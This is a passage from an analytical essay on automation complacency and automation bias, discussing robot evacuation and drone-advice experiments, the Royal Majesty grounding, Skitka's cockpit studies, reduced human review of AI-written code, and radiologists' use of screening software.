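A gap of 15 points between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but danger may not have caused it. The researchers ran two separate experiments with different robots, instructions and time limits, and did not assign people at random between them. Participants at a keyboard were also not in any danger. Obedience is a less likely explanation here than in the smoke experiment because participants could freely choose whether to use the robot. The comparison is weak evidence against the idea that threat makes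 people trust machines more. A proper test would randomly assign people to a threatening or a harmless version of the same situation and give them the same advice, from a machine and from a person.

Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, studied what people do when a robot directs them one way and a crowd runs the other. This tests the step from premise 1 to premise 2 as directly as any of these studies. In a simulated office, 480 people saw an emergency alert and a 40-second countdown, and a robot directed them to an exit on the right. Half of them also saw a group of animated human figures run past to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away. Nayyar and Wagner also varied whether the robot had taken a roundabout route earlier, and whether one robot led the way or a series of stationary robots pointed along it.

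| Share who followed the robot's directions | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| One robot leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point the way, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point the way, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

In every condition, the crowd made people less likely to follow the robot. Where the robot had made a mistake and then led the way, 78% of people went with the crowd. This is the reverse of the photograph experiments, in which people gave an algorithm more weight than 5,000 strangers. The difference makes sense if people follow whoever they think is more likely to know, since software may well be good at counting, but people running down a corridor may have seen the fire. Everyone followed the robot in the smoke experiment, but there was no crowd, so that result probably overstates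 how many people would do so in a busy building. Because everyone in Nayyar and Wagner's experiment faced the same emergency, it cannot show whether danger changed how people weighed the crowd against the robot.

Mistakes also mattered much more here than in the smoke. An earlier detour cut the share of people who followed the leading robot from 75% to 60% when there was no crowd, and from 45% to 12% when there was one. People who have just seen a robot get lost may still prefer it to having no guide, but abandon it as soon as they have an alternative.

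In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) compared four messages from a robot with the silent robot of the previous experiment. They used the hardest case for a leading robot, in which it had made an earlier mistake and a crowd was running the other way. When the robot simply invited people to follow it, 22% did, compared with 12% for the silent robot. Adding "because I am a robot" raised this to 25%. Neither increase was statistically significant. But 32% followed when it described itself as an *emergency* robot, and 44% when it claimed to know the closest exit.

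The last two messages appeal to authority and to information, and both worked better than silence. The claim about the exit gave people a reason to think the robot had information the crowd lacked. But the robot had just led them in a figure of eight, and they could not check its claim before the countdown ended. A longer explanation, in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than the short one and delayed them by about seven seconds.

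### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied decisions that would endanger other people, rather than the participants themselves as in the evacuation experiments. Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

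Participants did not know that the robot's answers were random, but it warned them that it could make mistakes. In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people changed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72% of the time, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 54%. In the second experiment, with 423 participants, people changed their answer 67% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 65% of the time, and their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 41%.

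Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That inference is harder than it sounds. A person who is right 72% of the time will agree with a random robot in about 6 of 12 rounds. With a robot that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, they will agree in about 8:

(0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1) × 12 ≈ 8.1

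Participants could not reliably tell these two robots apart in 12 rounds because Holbrook and colleagues never revealed the correct answers. In this respect, they were much like the man with the DNA test. Their mistake was to assume from the start that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, though they had no evidence for the difference.

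Holbrook and colleagues did not vary the threat. All participants played the same life-or-death scenario, and the researchers concede that the task was not particularly stressful. One result hints that stakes matter. People who had first identified a target as a civilian were less willing to change their answer than people who had first identified one as an enemy. They resisted the robot's advice more when accepting it would point towards killing someone.

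There is better evidence that people defer more when they are unsure. People who yielded to the robot had been less confident in their first answer (about 49 out of 100) than people who did not (66). This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the photograph experiments and with Sherif's findings.

To see whether people were merely deferring to the robot, Holbrook and colleagues asked how intelligent they thought it was. Those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests that they followed it at least partly because they thought it competent. But they gave these ratings after the task, and some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. Some may also have deferred to the researchers, who had presented the robot as a partner in the task. The robot's body and manner made little difference. A machine that only displayed its verdict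 in a text box changed people's answers 65% of the time, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid.

People seem more guarded when a machine advises them on what is right than when it advises them on what they saw. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, compared a robot with a human adviser on moral dilemmas. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. But these are participants' own explanations, and someone who had given in to the robot might not say so.

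Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online in one country. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked at national security more widely. They started from a conflict between earlier work on automation bias, which suggests that people are too confident in AI, and work on algorithm aversion, which suggests that they become more cautious about it as the stakes rise. The version published in 2024 reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from a human or an AI decision aid.

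People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. They found that the results also depended on the task's difficulty, people's general trust in AI, and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

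The experiment included both human and AI aids, so a general wish to please the researchers would not easily explain a difference between the two. But the researchers could not assign participants different levels of knowledge about AI, and people who know more about it may differ in other ways, such as education. None of the reported effects is an effect of danger, and answering a survey about national security is not dangerous. Nowotny leaves open the question of who believes a prediction and who discards it, and the study suggests that the answer depends partly on what people already know about the technology.

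### Ten followers of one system

Even where people follow algorithms as readily as they follow each other, a crowd and a shared predictor provide different evidence. Suppose a woman thinks a flood is as likely as not, then sees ten neighbours leave town because they expect one. Each neighbour made up their own mind from separate evidence, and each is right 80% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming. Each departure then multiplies the odds of a flood by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so ten departures multiply them by 4¹⁰, which makes a flood about a million times as likely as no flood.

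Suppose instead that all ten neighbours left because the same app told them to, and that the app is right 80% of the time. Together they are also right 80% of the time, so the odds of a flood are four to one, and the woman could have learned as much by looking at the app herself. If she has already looked at it, the ten departures should not change her mind, because following both the neighbours and the app, as premises 1 and 2 would have her do, means counting the same forecast eleven times.

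Sharing a system also makes it more likely that everyone is wrong at once. If ten people each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong and choose independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all follow the same system, and it is wrong equally often, that chance is one in five. Even in an information cascade, the first few people act on their own evidence, whereas people who all consulted the same app may have none.

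A single independent opinion is therefore worth more than it seems. Suppose an eleventh neighbour ignores the app and stays because she knows the river, and that her judgement is right 70% of the time. The ten who left all followed the app, so there are only two pieces of evidence, the app's warning and her judgement. Her decision to stay lowers the odds of a flood from 4 to 1 (80%) to 12 to 7 (about 63%), much lower than a headcount would suggest.

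The example assumes that everyone always follows the system. Real users follow it only some of the time, but Irlenbusch's survey includes evidence that the problem still arises. Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that working with an AI made individuals more accurate but also made their judgements more alike, so pooling those judgements improved accuracy less. Personalizing the advice could prevent this by helping people keep more of their independent information.

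## Why people stop monitoring reliable automation

Someone who follows a system can still watch it and take over when it fails. Premise 3 is that people stop doing so. The earliest evidence comes from aviation, where crews have long worked with autopilots. In December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet flew into the Everglades because its crew was busy with a faulty indicator light and didn't notice the plane losing height. When NASA began collecting confidential incident reports in 1976, its analysts used the word "complacency" for cases where a crew wrongly assumed that all was well and stopped paying attention.

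Researchers now define automation complacency in measurable terms, as monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants and therefore missing failures or noticing them late. In everyday use, "complacency" suggests smugness, and anyone can apply the word after an accident. Researchers still disagree about how much monitoring a given failure rate warrants.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

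The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current.

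The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, but it stood in the chart room behind the bridge console, where the officer on watch probably could not hear it. From then on, its small screen showed SOL and DR, meaning that it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The autopilot took the ship's position from this receiver, but its makers had not programmed it to check whether the receiver had marked the position as invalid. It kept steering what it calculated to be the planned course while the wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

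The crew had two safeguards, and the loose cable made both useless. The captain had his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm did not sound.

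A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the ship's true position when it ran aground, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship had been drifting off course for 28 hours and was probably more than ten miles from its intended route. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

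At about 6:45 that evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. He couldn't identify it by eye in the glare of the setting sun, but he assumed it was the right one. It was probably a buoy marking a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy, but he told the master he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket's radio towers, which ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran onto a shoal about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

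The officers had read coordinates off the GPS screen every hour without taking in the letters SOL and DR, although they knew what the letters meant. Researchers call this kind of lapse complacency. The second officer went further that evening and made a commission error, acting on the system's output despite having evidence against it.

The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have come to see checking a second source of position as unnecessary. It named their overreliance on automation as a probable cause, along with poor equipment design and poor training. In its letter to the cruise line, *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the board noted that the company had not bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision. The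 investigators also believed that an alarm that sounded until someone switched it off would have alerted the crew shortly after they left Bermuda. One accident cannot show how much each of these causes contributed, or whether the same officers would have watched a less reliable receiver more closely.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether a machine's reliability affects how well people monitor it. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they simultaneously kept a moving target centred with a joystick, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and monitored engine gauges. A computer routine detected and corrected most engine malfunctions, so participants had to step in only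 when it missed one.

For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 14 in 16 or 9 in 16. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the varying routine detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, detected nearly every malfunction however reliable the routine was. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with something else.

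The routine was about equally reliable on average in the constant and varying conditions, so the difference in monitoring came from constancy. A consistently mediocre routine can apparently make people less watchful too. Some of the people who monitored so poorly had a routine that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions, which few would call reliable. If these people made up half of the constant-reliability group, they detected at most 66% of the failures on average, even if the other half detected none.

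These participants saw the routine fail many times, whereas a pilot may fly for years without seeing an autopilot fail. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a session. Many people who had other tasks missed the failure, more often when it came late in the session than early. This is closer to the situation on the Royal Majesty, where the officers had no recent reason to doubt their receiver before its one failure.

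Experts make the same mistake. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

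### Attention and stated trust

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, explains complacency mainly through attention. People pay less attention to a task that seems to run without them and more to tasks where their own effort makes a visible difference. For example, someone using a joystick has to correct it constantly, but usually finds nothing new when they glance at an automated gauge. The review concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

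When researchers have asked people how much they trust automation, the answers have predicted only weakly how closely they monitor it. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its status indicators are as other influences on monitoring. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the status indicator was two small groups of letters on a screen in another room.

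*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple units that learns from experience. The network reproduced the basic complacency effect and the influence of varying reliability and task complexity, without representing attitudes such as trust. The model cannot prove that people work the same way, but it shows that complacency can arise without such attitudes.

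These findings suggest that people do monitor a steady system less, as the first part of premise 3 says, but mainly when they have other things to do. Most real cases meet this condition, because people usually automate a task so they can do something else. The premise does not depend on Nowotny's claim that people overestimate how much knowledge predictive systems have, because someone with a modest opinion of a system may still be too busy to check it.

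However, this evidence comes from systems whose failures a person could have noticed. The gauge in the simulation visibly left its normal range, and the second receiver on the Royal Majesty showed a different position. The man with the DNA test has nothing similar to watch. At best, experiments on monitoring show whether people keep making the checks they are able to make.

### When looking less is the right choice

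The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove the operator was careless. In a 2000 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and even the best way of dividing it will miss some failures. Researchers should therefore first work out how often a sensible person would check the automation.

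Suppose a technician does paperwork beside an automated filling machine. Once a minute she can glance at its gauge, which costs her 10 cents' worth of paperwork. If the machine develops a fault during that minute and she does not look, the fault ruins a batch worth $20. A glance is worth making when

chance of a fault × cost of missing it > cost of a glance.

Suppose a worker monitors a machine, each glance at it costs 10 cents, and catching a fault saves $20. If the machine develops a fault in one minute out of 100, each glance saves 0.01 × $20, or 20 cents, on average, so she should look every minute, and she will catch every fault. If her employer then buys a better machine, which develops a fault in only one minute out of 1,000, a glance saves 2 cents on average and still costs 10, so she should stop looking.

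She now catches no faults, but the average combined cost of faults and glances has fallen from 10 cents a minute to 2. An investigator who saw only the ruined batches might call her complacent, although she made the right choice. As systems improve, it can be sensible for people to miss a larger share of the remaining failures.

The choice is less stark when a fault persists and does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. The best interval between checks then grows with the square root of the average time between faults. If a machine fails a hundredth as often, its operator should check it a tenth as often, and each fault will last ten times as long on average before she notices it.

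Skipping checks is reasonable only when the stakes are modest. If a fault in the better machine would cause $2,000 of damage, a glance would save $2 on average and the technician should look every minute. The officers of the Royal Majesty had even more reason to look. If comparing the two receivers once per watch had cost $100 of their time per voyage, it would have been worthwhile as long as it prevented at least one $7 million accident in 70,000 voyages. The ship was drifting off course by only about half a mile an hour, so by checking once per watch they would have caught the error long before the ship reached the shoal.

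Moray's objection is harder to dismiss for the laboratory experiments, where missing a failure does no real harm. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the efficiency of different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation. In this model, unlike in the technician's case, the best way to monitor did not depend on the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as complacency would predict. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The results suggest that they did monitor poorly, but cast doubt on the idea that reliable automation gradually made them complacent.

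The comparison between constant and varying reliability is also hard to explain as sensible rationing of attention. When a routine misses 7 of 16 malfunctions, people have good reason to check for themselves, whether or not its reliability changes. But participants may not have known how often it failed, and those who rarely checked had little chance to find out.

### A label or an explanation

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, questioned whether complacency explains anything. They called it a folk model, an everyday notion that people mistake for a scientific explanation. An investigator might say the officers missed the letters on the GPS screen because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the letters, the investigator has described the same event twice, and no finding could disprove the explanation.

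Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three related concepts that had faced the same criticism: trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance, so claims about them can be tested and may prove false.

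The study of air traffic controllers best answers Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of complacency as an explanation. It used eye-movement recordings to measure how often controllers looked at the radar, separately from whether they missed the conflict, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. The 1993 experiment could also have found that people detected as many failures under constant reliability as under varying reliability. Accident investigators seldom have such evidence. Nobody recorded where the officers of the Royal Majesty were looking, so calling them complacent partly means inferring the cause from the outcome.

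Twenty years after their earlier critique, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object to the field's habit of treating people in a work system as if they were parts of a machine. Applied to the Royal Majesty, their objection would shift attention from the officers' shortcomings to the work they had to do, such as monitoring a receiver from another room.

### Reviewing code that AI has written

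Like the ship's officers, many software developers now check the output of a machine that usually works. Developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before the changes are merged into the rest. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

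The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

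Other results suggest that the reviewers were overloaded rather than complacent about AI. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests receiving a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were three times as many pull requests, so the number receiving one rose by about two thirds. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. If reviewers had come to trust AI more than they trusted their colleagues, they would probably have commented less on its code. The company also chose to send more code through automated review and, late in the study, automatic approval.

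Whether people now review too little depends on how often the code is faulty. He and colleagues found no sign that faults had become more common. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI did not see a larger share of reverts in their own work. If reverts were a complete measure of faults, the company would be like the technician with the better machine, and much of the earlier reviewing would have been unnecessary.

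But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and people who read less of the code may notice fewer problems. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss some defects, incidents, and hard-to-maintain code. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but do not rule out problems that take longer to appear. Similarly, no one complained about the GPS on the Royal Majesty for most of the voyage.

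*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review has also declined in open-source projects for AI research and development. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. In early 2024, the researchers detected no AI-written pull requests. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for code with traces of AI and to 46% for other code. Some of the other code may have been written by AI without leaving a trace. If not, the similar declines suggest that reviewers are short of time in general rather than especially trusting of AI.

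People may also be choosing which code to examine. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes two studies. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, while Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. These results are compatible if reviewers skip much of the AI-generated code and work hard on the rest. Moray would expect busy people to do this, but it protects the company only if reviewers can tell which changes are risky.

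Automated reviewers could fill the gap if they catch what people miss, but they are much less useful if they miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. The Royal Majesty's position alarm was useless for a similar reason once it was comparing one dead-reckoning estimate with another. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the claim that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of AI-written code. The survey cannot establish cause, and interviews suggested that developers may turn to AI because they have too much to review. One developer sometimes used an AI reviewer's comment only to find the relevant code, then read it and reached an independent conclusion.

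## Automation bias: missed events and wrong advice followed

A reviewer who skips a code change never sees the fault in it. People can also miss a fault when the evidence is in front of them, as the second officer of the Royal Majesty did when he acknowledged his lookouts' reports but kept trusting the GPS. The second half of premise 3 is about this second kind of failure, in which people act on a system's answer even though they have a way to check it.

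The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied such failures with NASA in the 1990s and called the tendency automation bias. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) describes it as a mental shortcut that replaces vigilant checking. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the system did not announce it, such as overlooking a typo that a spellchecker failed to underline. A commission error is following a system's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, such as accepting a spellchecker's change to a surname when the letter being answered shows the correct spelling.

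Automation bias and complacency overlap, but either can occur alone. A gardener who leaves an automatic sprinkler unchecked all summer, although its valve has already stuck twice, is complacent. This is not automation bias, because the sprinkler gives her no information to use in place of other sources. A man who asks a tax program whether he can deduct the cost of a desk, and enters the answer without opening the official guide beside him, shows automation bias. He is not complacent, because he has no running machine to monitor. The two overlap in omission errors, since someone who relies on an alarm to signal trouble has usually also stopped watching for it.

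### Eighty students in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. Their tasks were to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and press other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. The flights contained 100 such events, one every 40 seconds on average.

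Half of the students also had an aid that displayed messages about the events and what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six, for example by naming a different button from the one the gauges indicated. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students therefore had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted the gauges.

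Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18, so the events were easy to notice. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which is 59% accuracy. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article about the 1999 journal version, reports that the students missed 41%, which matches the 59%. The 65% may be a mistake, since it is also the share of wrong directives that students followed.

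Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. The averages show where they gained and lost:

| Average number correct | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

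Skitka does not report the 6.0, which comes from subtracting the other two figures from the total. The figure makes sense because students without the aid had no wrong directives to follow.

The aid added about 11 correct responses on the events it got right and removed about 6 on those it got wrong, an average gain of 0.13 per event and an average loss of 0.52 per event, respectively. If students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, one that was wrong about one time in five, the gains and losses would have balanced. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If errors on the 12 events where the aid failed had been twice as serious as other errors, the aided students would have done worse overall.

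These results do not fit well with Moray's defence that people who look less may be dividing their attention sensibly. Students who left the gauges to the aid could have put more effort into the joystick task, but they did not track the target significantly better than the others. They also rated the session as equally difficult and reported as much effort.

The students underestimated the aid. After the flights, they guessed on average that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives had been correct, but the true figure was 94% for both. So people may follow a system that they believe is wrong nearly one time in five, even when they can see a perfectly accurate gauge. These students relied on the aid too much even though they did not have the inflated view of its knowledge that Nowotny describes.

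The students also rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people may treat a computer as a teammate and slack off, as they do when they share a task with other people. Another suggestion was that they may obey it as an authority.

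Either explanation would help connect premise 1 to premise 2, because people would be treating a machine as they treat each other. But the students gave their ratings after the flights, and someone who had ignored the gauges for an hour may have been describing what they had done. The correlation is equally consistent with ordinary laziness and a social response to the computer.

The report is also inconsistent about the students' opinions of the aid. According to its text, those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but its table shows the opposite. Students who believed the aid had given more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Doubt may have led these students to check the aid, or they may have noticed more of its mistakes because they were already checking.

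Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterward they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to keep the engine running.

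### Adding a second person

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch the aid's mistakes. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew four simulated flights with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

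Across all conditions, omission errors averaged 1.85 and commission errors 3.25, out of six. Pairs made about as many of each as people working alone. If the second person had kept a separate and equally careful watch, pairs should have missed far fewer events. Missing 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of 31%, so two independent observers would both miss an event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, an improvement that large would very probably have shown up, though a small one might not have.

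The co-pilots might have caught more if they had not also had arithmetic to do. People also tend to watch less carefully in groups. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Skitka also mentions a NASA study in which pairs of professional pilots still made automation errors, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

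This weakens the idea that other people will correct a machine's mistakes, because they can do so only if they check something other than the machine. Skitka's co-pilots could have read the gauges, but if both members of a pair wait for the aid's messages, they are no better informed than one person doing the same.

Skitka also tried two ways of getting students to check the aid's directives. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference. The other method was training, which came in three versions. Some students learned that they could check the directives, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, these three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong directives. Only the third group did reliably better than the others, and it still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

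None of the training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong directive gives a trained person something to check, while an event the aid fails to announce does not. Catching such an event requires watching the gauges throughout the flight, which seems unnecessary when the aid is usually accurate.

### Looking at the gauge and believing it

The students who followed wrong directives may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the aid instead. To distinguish these explanations, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios that set out both sources of information.

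In one experiment, 70 students imagined piloting an aircraft after hearing a loud bang. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students read how often each source was correct, decided which engine to turn off, and repeated this 18 times with different details. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Students who read about an overheating car or a nuclear reactor did not favour the computer overall either.

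Skitka concludes that commission errors have much the same cause as omission errors, namely that people do not look. If so, automation bias is mostly a problem of attention, like complacency, rather than misplaced faith in computers. The evidence is indirect, though, because comparing two written percentages is very different from handling a busy cockpit. A third possibility is that people look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their GPS screen.

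The car and reactor scenarios suggest another cause of commission errors. When one source indicated that action was needed and the other indicated that all was well, students tended to follow the one that indicated action. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average score in the reactor scenario was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the flight simulator, the aid usually prompted students to act, while the gauges usually indicated no action or a different one. Some students may therefore have pressed the wrong button because they were inclined to act, rather than because they deferred to the computer.

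Skitka also varied the danger in these scenarios, and there was no sign that greater danger made students favour the computer. In half of the reactor decisions, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could expose local people to radioactivity. Students were then more inclined to shut it down, but about equally whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. In the aircraft scenario, being far from an airport did not make them more likely to follow the computer. This is limited evidence on whether danger makes people trust machines more, because the danger was imaginary and the alternative to the computer was a gauge rather than another person.

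### When relying on an aid is reasonable

The gauges in Skitka's simulator were always right, so following the aid against them was always a mistake. People outside the laboratory seldom have an infallible gauge. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to calling every such error "over-reliance" or "complacency". They argue that these words suggest a single cause, too much trust, and lead designers to treat better training as the natural remedy.

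Their main example is breast-cancer screening. Radiologists examine X-rays and decide which women to recall for further tests, while software marks areas that might be cancerous. Earlier studies had concluded that, on average, the software either helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors for some radiologists on some cases but increased them for others on other cases. The increase could occur even among radiologists who said they mistrusted the software.

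One way the software can cause a missed cancer is through sound reasoning. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint spot that she thinks has a 10% chance of being cancer, and that she recalls any woman whose chance is at least 5%. The software marks 90% of cancers that look like this and 40% of harmless spots. It leaves this spot unmarked, which happens with 10% of the cancers and 60% of the harmless spots. The odds of cancer therefore fall from 1 to 9 to

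(1 × 0.1) to (9 × 0.6) = 0.1 to 5.4,

which is a chance of about 2%. By her own standard, she should not recall the woman.

Out of 1,000 women with such spots, 100 have cancer, and the software leaves ten of those cancers unmarked. The radiologist would have recalled all 1,000 women without the software. Using it, she misses those ten cancers but spares 540 healthy women unnecessary tests. An investigator who looked only at the missed cancers would count ten omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues call behaviour like the radiologist's normative reliance, meaning that a rational decision-maker would do the same.

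The procedure in the screening study did not allow radiologists to cancel a recall they had already decided on, on the grounds that the software had left the area unmarked. A radiologist who did so could be reasoning well from the software's record while using the software in a way its designers had ruled out. Whether her policy is good depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary test, and on whether she knows the software's true error rates.

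Other causes do not involve relying on the software. Software that marks more cancers usually marks more harmless spots too, and examining them takes time and attention that the radiologist could have spent on the rest of the image. If a correct mark appears among many obviously false ones, she may distrust them all and miss a cancer that the software found. Radiologists may also rely on software they distrust when an image is hard to read and they have no better evidence. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were difficult to detect.

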